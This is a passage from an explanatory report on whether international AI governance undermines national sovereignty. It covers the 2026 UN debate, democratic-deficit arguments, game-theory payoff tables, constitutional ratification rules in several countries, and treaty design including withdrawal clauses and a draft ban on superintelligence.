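| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines | Majority of governments plus the European Parliament; the Commission alone decides on individual models | Amend the Act through the EU, or leave the EU | European Parliament passed and amended it; national parliaments could object but not veto |
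| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force, but with no court or fines | Each country or the EU decides whether to join; all must accept amendments | About three months' notice | European Parliament consented for the EU; other countries follow their own procedures |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | None | General Assembly appoints the panel by majority; the Dialogue makes no binding decisions | A government can ignore the advice or stay away | No required vote |
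| North American source-code clause | Binding, with possible trade penalties | All three countries had to accept it | Six months' notice, for the whole agreement | Approved the agreement; Congress could not amend it |
| US–China understandings of 2026 | Political promises only | Both presidents had to agree | Either can abandon them at any time | None |

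## The sovereignty objection and the replies to it

Governments outside the EU have given supranational bodies very little control over AI. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the United Nations to ask for closer cooperation, and President Trump condemned international control of AI as a "globalist scheme".

### The dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed two steps to follow putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with government support because some of this coordination is legally difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though Amodei warned that checking compliance would be hard. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

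He would first seek narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A more ambitious deal could set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, because he thinks a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

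An ordinary treaty could cover all of this. Amodei's suggestion to CBS of "joint governance" by elected governments went further, but in the exchange that Obsolete quotes, he also said he did not know about "handing over" the technology. He did not say whether the other governments could outvote the United States. If they could, the arrangement would be supranational.

On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions about AI, and that "governments accountable to the people they serve" had to shape them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei said that badly managed AI could threaten humanity. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that none of its members could contain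 the danger alone.

Trump had rejected international oversight in a speech to the General Assembly the day before. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he refused to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, as quoted by MeriTalk, and he urged other countries to do the same for their own people. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in similar words in February, according to The Telegraph India, so he was not only replying to Amodei.

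Altman had asked for cooperation between accountable governments, which does not require a global regulator. The United States also does not have much reason to fear losing control of AI to the Security Council, where it has a veto, though countries without a veto have more reason to worry.

Kratsios accepted international talks as long as they did not "drift towards global governance", according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

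Before the Assembly met, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding AI safety measures. Neither the United States nor China supported the call, so *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) is only partly right to describe the White House and its allies as isolated in opposing ground rules. Trump said China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

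### Officials whom voters cannot remove

Kratsios's argument is about accountability, since American voters can remove their own representatives but not the officials of an international body. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl gave a classic version of this argument in *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999). He thought international organisations could not be democratic, and called them "bureaucratic bargaining systems". Citizens already have little control over their own government's foreign policy, he argued, and would have even less over an international organisation. These organisations also lack the parties and shared public debate that help voters hold politicians to account at home.

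A Danish voter also has much less influence in the EU than in Denmark, because Denmark has about 6 million people and the EU has about 450 million.

Dahl thought the benefits of international organisations could outweigh some loss of democratic control, but he wanted people to count that loss as a disadvantage. He did not conclude that countries should stay out of these organisations.

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) that critics of the EU compared it with an ideal democracy that no country has achieved. National democracies also leave interest rates to central bankers and constitutional disputes to judges, and voters can't remove most of these people directly. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an appointed commerce secretary could suspend an AI model, and private verifiers would judge companies' precautions.

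But Moravcsik's defence works less well for AI than for most EU business. It relied partly on the EU dealing with subjects that few voters care much about, while taxes, pensions and schools stayed with national governments. AI no longer fits that description in the United States, where it became an election issue in 2026. Congress can also change an American agency's powers by passing a law, but it would need other countries' agreement to change an international agency's powers.

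In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Moravcsik argued that international organisations can strengthen democracy at home by weakening narrow interest groups, protecting individuals and minorities, and improving public debate. The UN's scientific panel could help improve public debate, because legislators with little expertise could compare its reports with what AI companies tell them.

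Interest groups also lobby for international rules. Companies wanted the source-code clauses in trade agreements, and those clauses make it harder for some legislatures to inspect AI. Whether an international body would weaken the industry's influence therefore depends on who writes its rules and who has access to its officials.

Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, replies more generally that critics wrongly assume that global governance means a world government, and that a world government could not be democratic. He is right that governments can cooperate through agreements and councils instead. He also thinks they could make global governance more democratic than the UN is now, but admits that doing so remains a challenge. This possibility is little help to voters whose government is about to join a body with no democratic procedures.

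### Decisions that later voters cannot undo

International rules can be hard to change or leave, so a new majority could win an election on a promise about AI and still be unable to keep it for some time.

But deployment can be even harder to reverse than joining a treaty, because a country can leave most treaties, while a company can't recall model weights it has published. Voters could still end a slowdown, but no later election could correct the mistake if a company lost control of a superintelligence.

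But slowing down also causes permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A later change of policy would not help people who had died waiting for an AI-designed treatment.

One compromise is an end date, after which an agreement lapses unless legislatures renew it. Voters would get a regular chance to reconsider, but countries might secretly prepare to race as the date approached.

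Some proposals would deliberately penalise countries for leaving an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has proposed a deal between the United States and China under which, if it broke down, each country could destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal began. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

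This would discourage cheating, since a country that broke the agreement would lose much of what it needed to race. But a newly elected American government would face the same loss if it left honestly. Congress could keep all its formal powers over AI and still find it very hard to change course.

### Votes for undemocratic governments

Each of the 193 states in the UN General Assembly has one vote, including the many that do not hold free elections. A supranational AI body with the same voting rule could let those governments help bind a democracy to rules it opposed.

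Amodei's "joint governance" would avoid this by including only elected governments. But the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. A group of democracies also couldn't bind Chinese developers. China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

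If China had a vote, Americans would share authority over AI with a government that its own people can't remove. If China stayed out, the rules would not cover America's main competitor.

A treaty can avoid this choice, because a country can make promises to a rival without giving it a vote. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors verify this. Neither country could impose further limits on the other. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 2019 Trump accused Russia of cheating and withdrew the United States from the treaty after six months' notice.

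Inspectors would find it harder to check AI development than to count missiles, so they would need different methods. But the INF Treaty is a good precedent for cooperating with an undemocratic state while elected representatives keep control over what their own country accepts. It also shows that a treaty which is easy to leave may not last.

### Foreign rules and the First Amendment

James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center argues in The Blaze (2026) that a multinational system could import foreign restrictions on what AI may say or create. He cites the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act as examples of governments regulating online content in the name of safety. He wants any international agreement to preserve the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

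American courts would not enforce a treaty that violated the First Amendment. A company might still choose to apply foreign rules to American users because running one version of a model everywhere is cheaper, but this can happen without a treaty. The EU and Britain passed their laws on their own, and American platforms already have to follow them when they serve users there. Refusing to join an international body would not remove the pressure to apply those rules to American users too.

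The agreements Amodei suggests starting with are also much narrower than the laws Czerniawski criticises. A ban on AI help with biological weapons restricts what a chatbot may write but does not regulate political speech. Czerniawski's concern is more reasonable if an international body can decide for itself what counts as "safety". Officials could then extend its authority from weapons to offensive or misleading content without asking legislators again. A treaty that listed the dangers it covered would make this harder.

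Czerniawski also objects to "unelected experts" deciding what Americans may build, and argues that large companies can absorb the cost of rules more easily than new competitors. Both objections also apply to national regulators. Legislators can reduce the second problem by exempting smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and an international agreement could include a similar exemption.

### Would stopping superintelligence require unchecked power?

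Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a different objection in October 2025 to the ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence. He argued that without global coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But he thought an organisation able to prevent this everywhere would be dangerous too. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi summarises the result Ball feared as a global organisation with "essentially unchecked power". Ball also did not see how existing AI research could continue if developers had to prove superintelligence safe first.

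The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a plan. He questioned whether enforcement would have to look the way Ball imagined and asked why, even if it did, that would be worse than doing nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz denied that the only choices were an all-powerful organisation and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

Max Tegmark, whose institute published the Statement, compared it to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters called for a ban before defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce. That difference is relevant, although Mowshowitz was not convinced that it was. A country that bans child labour protects its own children even if its neighbours do nothing, whereas a ban on superintelligence could fail everywhere if one developer ignored it.

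The power an international body would need depends on what it has to do. Finding out who is training very powerful models and being able to stop them are both necessary, but different organisations could do each. Inspectors could report a violation and leave governments to respond. Kokotajlo's plan relies on about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI being in large data centres that countries could declare. Inspectors who checked those sites would have much less power than a global police force.

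This may not last. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites. Ball's fear would then be more realistic, because effective enforcement could require watching ordinary businesses and universities.

Doing nothing could also concentrate power. A company or government that controlled the first superintelligence might have an advantage that no court or legislature could check. Ball's argument is a good reason to limit an international body's powers and to let governments dismiss its leaders, but it only weakly supports an unrestricted race.

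### People who have no vote where AI is built

Kratsios says representatives in other countries should legislate for their own people, but most countries have no frontier AI company to regulate. Their parliaments can restrict how people use AI within their borders, but they can't stop an American company from training a model or criminals abroad from using it to attack hospitals in their own countries.

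These countries still depend on decisions made elsewhere if they use American models. In February Kratsios described "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people. But when the US government suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign users had no vote on the decision.

Coeckelbergh makes this a moral argument. Even if the EU and a few other places regulate AI well, he argues, people elsewhere still lack protection. He thinks the case for global governance doesn't depend on the view that countries without a common authority would race to the bottom. That view resembles Thomas Hobbes's claim that individuals without a state would live in constant danger. Coeckelbergh also argues that the case doesn't depend on superintelligence, because bias, job losses and privacy violations cross borders too.

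But being affected by a decision doesn't automatically entitle someone to an equal vote on it. American interest rates affect borrowers worldwide, yet few people think Brazilians should help elect the officials who oversee the Federal Reserve. If everyone affected by AI had an equal vote, Americans would be a small minority of those voting on rules for their own companies. The argument more convincingly supports obligations to foreigners, such as warning their governments about dangerous capabilities and compensating people for serious harm.

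International agreements can also give voters some control they now lack. Congress can't order a Chinese company to test a model, but it could approve a treaty in which China promised to require such tests. Americans would accept limits on their own companies in exchange for limits on companies they otherwise can't influence. People who raise the sovereignty objection count the limits on American companies as a loss but often overlook the limits on foreign ones.

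### How much trust would restraint require?

Governments often argue that they can't slow AI development because a rival would overtake them. If each country would do better by racing no matter what the other did, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and might need an outside authority to enforce an agreement. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a "stag hunt", named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

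In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after the hare. Landemore and Tang compare the stag to AI that countries develop slowly enough to make safe, and the hare to a temporary lead.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. The table gives the benefit to the country making the choice, with made-up numbers.

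| Its choice | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, a country that holds back can expect 4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*. A country that races gets 3 either way. Holding back is therefore better only if 4*p* is greater than 3, meaning the country is more than 75 per cent confident that the other will hold back too.

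That is a lot of trust to ask of Washington and Beijing. But changing the payoffs changes how much they need:

| Change to the payoffs | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 75% |
| Inspectors catch a violation early, so holding back alone pays 2 | More than 50% |
| A race between both countries is so dangerous that it pays each only 1 | More than 50% |
| Racing pays 5 if the other holds back and 1 if both race | No level is enough |

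Inspections make each country more confident that the other is complying. They also reduce the damage if one doesn't comply, because the country that held back can resume before it falls far behind. Neither effect requires an authority that can give both countries orders.

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back scores 4*p*, while racing scores 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, so racing is always better by one point. To change that, countries would need to add a penalty for racing of more than one point. A supranational body could impose it, but countries could also punish each other through trade restrictions or Kokotajlo's kill switches.

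Much therefore depends on what leaders think winning is worth. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins AI" wins, which sounds more like the last row than a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang think a lead could be temporary and might "ruin everyone, the leader included". If Trump came to share this view, an agreement would be easier to reach without any change in the law.

More countries make the problem harder. If one country has two rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that both hold back is 81 per cent, which meets the 75 per cent threshold. With three rivals, the chance that all hold back falls to 73 per cent, below the threshold. This is a good reason to start with the United States and China and add other countries once inspections work.

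America's lead also affects the payoffs. mtslive, in *America First*, argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether the United States could slow down alone. If it could slow down temporarily without losing its lead, the payoff from holding back alone would be above 0. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China. International restraint would then be less urgent, although the United States would still need an agreement before China caught up.

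The payoff of 4 is also open to dispute, because "holding back" could mean anything from more testing to stopping altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports a slower pace but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, points to AI's benefits, and says companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Such an agreement would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not the other two reasons. Better inspections can't produce an agreement between people who disagree about what they would gain from it.

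### When there is no national law to override

Kratsios said that American representatives will legislate, but Congress has not yet done so for frontier AI. A treaty that required outside tests before a model's release would therefore mainly take power from company executives, who are also unelected.

The objection still has some force, because a treaty would limit what Congress could do later. Voters may also want their representatives to leave AI unregulated, and a country that can't make that choice has lost some of its sovereignty. Congress has not clearly chosen this, however, because its main AI bills stalled before either chamber voted on them.

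How much power Congress would lose depends on whether the treaty sets a minimum or a maximum. If it required every country to test frontier models, Congress could still demand more tests, or require a licence. If it also barred countries from adding their own requirements, Congress would lose those options too. National parliaments in the EU mostly accepted the second kind of limit under the AI Act.

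AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with American regulation and then try to expand it internationally. This order would let elected representatives decide what they want before diplomats bargain over it, and China might take American proposals more seriously if American companies already followed them.

The drawback is that this process takes time. In September, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. Even if Congress passed a law quickly, an international agreement based on it would probably come too late to address that danger.

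But urgency is a dangerous reason to avoid a legislative vote. In November Amodei wrote that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" to efficiency or security, according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. He was writing about whether AI systems should govern people, but the principle applies equally to governments. A president could agree to a short emergency pause and ask Congress to approve anything longer.

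Coeckelbergh supports global governance but worries about who would write the rules. He dislikes the influence of executives such as Altman, who help create a problem and then offer to solve it. An international body that relied on a few companies for expertise could be formally accountable to governments and still depend heavily on the businesses it was supposed to control.

### Cooperation without a supranational body

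Most of these arguments are much stronger against a body that can outvote its members than against cooperation in general. The US government draws this distinction when it rejects a global regulator but holds talks with China. A treaty with fixed duties would go further than talks without giving any foreign government a vote on new American rules. Voters could vote out the president who negotiated it and the senators who approved it.

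Kokotajlo's plan would follow this approach. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would verify that it did so, with no single global regulator. The verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, according to the plan. This seems affordable, if those estimates are right.

Verification would still reduce national control in practice. Foreign inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and a government might accept limits on its data centres to satisfy them. The kill switches would be a much larger concession because they would let China disable American infrastructure. That could constrain Congress more than a seat on a weak international council would, even though China would gain no vote in any organisation. The sovereignty objection therefore can't depend only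 on whether a body is formally supranational.

Rules that need frequent updates, such as a computing threshold, are the hardest case for a treaty with fixed duties. Ratifying each change could take too long, but letting the treaty's parties adopt changes by majority vote would bring back the sovereignty objection.

Legislatures could instead approve a range in advance. For example, a treaty could set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and let governments lower it to as low as 10<sup>25</sup> if they all agreed, without returning to their parliaments. Each government would keep a veto, and legislators would know the strictest threshold they were accepting. Going below it would require another ratification vote.

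## National and treaty rules that limit a transfer of power

A country's constitution would determine who had to approve joining a treaty that created an international AI regulator. In some countries, the voters or a minority in parliament could block it. The treaty's terms would determine how much control the country kept after joining.

### The American president's choice of route

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 senators can always block one. In the new Senate, an AI treaty that every Democrat supported could still need 11 Republican votes, compared with four for most bills.

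Presidents can avoid this vote by asking both chambers to approve an agreement by majority, as with an ordinary law, or by making an agreement on their own authority and reporting it to Congress afterwards. Presidents have used these routes for more than nine in ten of the country's international agreements since the Second World War.

The two-thirds rule for treaties is weaker protection than it looks, because courts have not settled when a president must use the treaty route. In 2001 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, calling this a political question.

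An agreement that a president makes alone is also easy for the next president to abandon. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again.

American courts also provide some protection. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ruling of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas courts without a law from Congress. In 2006, an appeals court refused to enforce decisions that members of the Montreal Protocol made after the United States ratified it. The court said that treating those decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating lawmaking to an international body. An international AI regulator would probably need an American official, acting under an American statute, to enforce its orders against OpenAI.

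### Supermajorities in Denmark and Norway

Denmark's parliament can approve an ordinary treaty by a simple majority. If the treaty gives an international body powers that the constitution assigns to Danish authorities, Article 20 requires five-sixths of all members, or 150 of 179. If the bill wins a simple majority but not five-sixths, the government can put it to a referendum (Krunke 2014, *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*). A transfer too large for Article 20 would need a constitutional amendment, which involves a general election and then a referendum.

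The rules for referendums under Article 20 of Denmark's constitution favour the government. To defeat a bill, opponents need a majority of the votes cast and the votes of at least 30 per cent of the electorate. At 50 per cent turnout, a bill would pass even if 59 per cent of voters opposed it. In 1992 turnout was 83 per cent, and a "no" vote of 50.7 per cent was enough to reject the EU's Maastricht Treaty. Danes accepted it a year later, after their government negotiated opt-outs.

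The Unified Patent Court is a closer precedent for an AI regulator because it is a specialised European court whose rulings bind companies directly. Denmark's government could not get five-sixths of parliament to support joining the court, so it held a referendum in 2014, and 62.5 per cent voted yes.

Article 20 gives less protection once Denmark has joined a body. A group of citizens argued that the EU's Lisbon Treaty needed the Article 20 procedure, partly because the treaty extended majority voting between governments. The Danish Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that new voting rules need this procedure only if they change an organisation so fundamentally that it takes on a new identity, and that the Lisbon Treaty did not need it. If Denmark joined an AI body that decided unanimously, a simple majority in parliament could probably agree later to let other countries outvote Denmark.

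Norway requires a three-quarters majority in parliament to transfer powers to an international organisation, with at least two-thirds of the 169 members present. If everyone attends, 43 members can block a transfer, and the government cannot bypass them with a referendum. Under the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), a transfer of powers normally means that an international organisation can bind Norwegian citizens and businesses without a separate decision by Norwegian authorities.

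But Norway's parliament also approves transfers "of limited significance" by a simple majority. The campaign group No to the EU objects in *Norwegian Supreme Court to rule on unconstitutional transfer of sovereignty* that the constitution does not contain these words. The group sued over EU energy rules that gave a European supervisory body some power over Norway's energy market, and lost. The Supreme Court found the transfer limited, partly because the body's powers were subsidiary, according to the court's summary, *The ACER case*.

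The campaigners are right that the exception is not in the text. It grew out of parliamentary practice, especially after Norway joined the European Economic Area, which gives it access to the EU's market. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2021-655-P* (2021) describes that practice and adds that the three-quarters rule does not cover organisations Norway does not belong to. Giving such an organisation a major power would require a constitutional amendment.

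### Referendums in Ireland and Switzerland

Ireland's rule comes from a lawsuit by Raymond Crotty, an economist who opposed the Single European Act, a treaty that expanded European cooperation. In 1987 the Irish Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the government could not ratify the treaty's section on foreign policy without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. That section mostly committed governments to consult each other and seek common positions. The majority thought the state would be giving up its freedom to set its own foreign policy, even though the section gave no outside body power over Irish citizens.

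Voters approved the treaty, and Ireland has held a referendum on every major EU treaty since. Voters rejected the Nice Treaty in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, then accepted each in a second vote after Ireland obtained assurances on subjects such as military neutrality. Because of those assurances, the criticism that the government kept asking until it got the answer it wanted is only partly fair.

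Ireland requires a referendum for only some treaties, and parliament can sometimes remove the need for one. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked ratification of an EU trade deal with Canada because Irish courts would have had to enforce investment tribunals' awards almost automatically. But most of the judges said parliament could make ratification possible by giving Irish courts more power to refuse to enforce those awards. An AI treaty could similarly let a national court review an order before it took effect.

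Switzerland's constitution requires a referendum before the country joins a "supranational community" or an organisation for collective security. The proposal needs a majority of voters and a majority of the cantons, the regions that make up the country. When Switzerland voted to join the United Nations in 2002, 54.6 per cent of voters were in favour, but the cantons approved membership by only 12 to 11.

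Switzerland might be able to join an international AI regulator without a double majority of voters and cantons. The Swiss government usually defines a supranational community as having fairly broad powers, which a body that only decided on AI models might not have. Opponents could still force a vote by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days, but the treaty would then need only a majority of voters.

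### What Germany's parliament cannot give away

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court allowed ratification of the Lisbon Treaty but limited what parliament could transfer. To keep German elections meaningful, parliament must retain enough control over matters such as criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, welfare and education. The constitution protects the core of democracy even from a two-thirds majority.

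Regulating chatbots is probably not on that list, but letting a foreign body decide how Germany's army uses AI might be. The judgment also makes it harder to extend a body's powers later. Both chambers of parliament must usually pass a law before a German minister agrees to use EU treaty clauses that replace unanimity with majority voting. Denmark's court was much less strict about changes in voting rules.

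Germany's constitutional court also enforces voting requirements strictly. In 2020 it struck down the country's approval of the Unified Patent Court because the constitution required the support of two-thirds of all members of the lower house, and only about 35 had been present, all voting yes. That requirement covers transfers of power closely connected to the EU. An ordinary law can be enough for other international organisations, so transferring power to a global AI body might require fewer votes in Germany than transferring it to a European body.

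### One treaty in three countries

A treaty could create an international board on which each member government has one vote. A majority of the board could forbid the release of an AI model in all member countries. The ban could bind companies directly, or it could bind governments, which would then have to stop the release under their own laws.

| | Ban binds companies directly | Ban binds governments, which must enforce it |
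|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of the Senate, or a majority in each chamber | The same, or possibly the president alone if existing law allows enforcement |
| Denmark | Five-sixths of parliament, or a referendum | Probably a simple majority |
| Norway | Three-quarters of parliament, unless the transfer is "of limited significance" | Probably a simple majority |

The result for the company is the same in both columns, but the difference is large for Danish voters because the drafters could remove the need for a referendum by changing whom the board addresses. Ireland's approach in the Crotty case is better suited to catching such a change, since it depends on whether the government has given up its freedom to decide.

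In the United States, a president might be able to enforce some of the board's bans without asking Congress, by using export controls as in the June suspension of Anthropic's models. A company could challenge this in court, and the next president could stop cooperating.

Norway's parliament could approve the transfer by a simple majority only if the transfer counts as limited. That would be hard to defend, because a ban by the board would stop Norwegian hospitals and businesses from using a new model, and the board's powers, unlike the energy body's, would not be subsidiary. A government could still argue that the board would rarely affect Norway, which has no leading frontier developer.

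Denmark's EU membership adds a further complication. The EU's AI Act already covers the release of general-purpose models, and the EU can often claim the sole right to make treaties that affect its own rules. The EU could join the board on behalf of all 27 members, as it joined the Council of Europe's AI convention. Danish ministers would vote on that decision in the Council of the EU, but the Danish parliament might never hold an Article 20 vote because the power would already belong to the EU.

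### Agreed standards with national enforcement

Countries can keep more control by agreeing on safety standards and leaving enforcement to their own officials and courts. A national parliament then decides the penalties, and a company can appeal to judges at home.

The drawback of these limits is uneven compliance. Countries in the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). One late climate plan does little damage by itself, but an AI agreement could fail because one country did not supervise one developer.

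*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, proposed that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed standards, and the country would supervise its own developers. To put pressure on uncertified countries, certified ones would refuse to import products that relied on AI from them, and could also stop selling them advanced chips.

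In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its safety rating in 2023. The restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its regulator, which remained under Mexican control.

Certification leaves a parliament formally free to refuse the standards, though a country that depends on imported chips might have little choice in practice. Certification could also penalize every company in a country for the failures of one regulator. It would pose little threat to the United States, as would the chip penalties in Landemore's plan.

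### Opt-outs and votes on amendments

The WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 contains several protections that an AI treaty could copy. Its members can adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus, but an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, so a parliament can insist on voting on each one. Countries can also exclude parts of the agreement by entering reservations, as long as these don't defeat its purpose.

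The rules are looser for technical and scientific annexes. Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), member countries can decide that a new annex will bind every member that does not reject it within six months, much as an amendment to the International Health Regulations does. An AI treaty with the same clause could treat a computing threshold as a technical matter, even though lowering it might ban a company's next model.

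Requiring a vote in every parliament would avoid that problem, but a computing threshold can become outdated while parliaments vote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If ratifying a lower threshold took two years, developers could by then build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing. Countries that had not yet ratified would also attract developers who wanted to avoid the new limit.

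The Pandemic Agreement also denies the WHO secretariat (its staff and director-general) "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. It rules out orders to impose lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. This is a good answer to the fear that unelected officials will give orders to elected governments. But the clause restricts only the secretariat, not member countries voting together, so the rules on amendments are just as important.

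In an AI treaty, this clause would stop the secretariat from ordering a country to block a model. The secretariat could still test models and publish warnings, which may be enough if governments act on them. A treaty meant to stop a release when a government refuses to act would need to give someone else the power to block it.

Even with these protections, the Pandemic Agreement has been slow to finish. Countries have scheduled three more rounds of talks on its unfinished annex for early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

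### Expiry dates and withdrawal

Legislators may accept a strict treaty more readily if it ends on a fixed date. Finke proposes an agreement between NATO countries and China that would limit the computing used to train AI for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the countries could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

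Finke's organisation could only make proposals, so the decision would stay with governments. But one government could refuse every proposal and wait for the limit to lapse, whether or not AI had become safer. Companies would also know from the fixed date when to lobby.

Finke would also let a country leave early, with four months' notice, after "extraordinary events", a condition common in arms control treaties. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took four months, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave before that country caught up.

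Other treaties have handled withdrawal in different ways:

| Agreement | Notice | Condition | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | Extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events | North Korea announced its exit in 2003, but many countries do not recognise it |
| Paris Agreement | One year | Only after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
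| WHO Pandemic Agreement | One year | Only after the first two years | Not yet in force |

Finke rates the extraordinary-events condition highly for preserving sovereignty but poorly for verifiability, because countries can disagree about whether an event qualifies. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Omitting it would make the agreement more stable but give a parliament much more reason to reject it.

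Countries also differ in who may decide to leave a treaty. Denmark's government needs parliament's consent to withdraw from a treaty that parliament approved. American presidents have withdrawn from treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, without a vote in Congress. An easy exit can therefore strengthen a president more than it strengthens elected legislators.

### A treaty to ban superintelligence

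Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. It would also ban research that makes AI more capable. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

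At first, only the United States and China would vote, as members of an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed. Other countries could suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would take effect once the Council approved them. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

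Americans would therefore keep a veto over permanent changes, while Danes, who have a vote in the EU, would have none. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it could respond quickly and would reflect who builds frontier AI, and they expect it to admit other powerful countries. Their defense is realistic about who has power over AI, but it gives Denmark's parliament little reason to join.

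The draft would also limit American control by requiring written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A single Chinese official could therefore stop a company's run in California, and an American official could do the same in Shanghai. This goes beyond the usual objection that a country could be outvoted.

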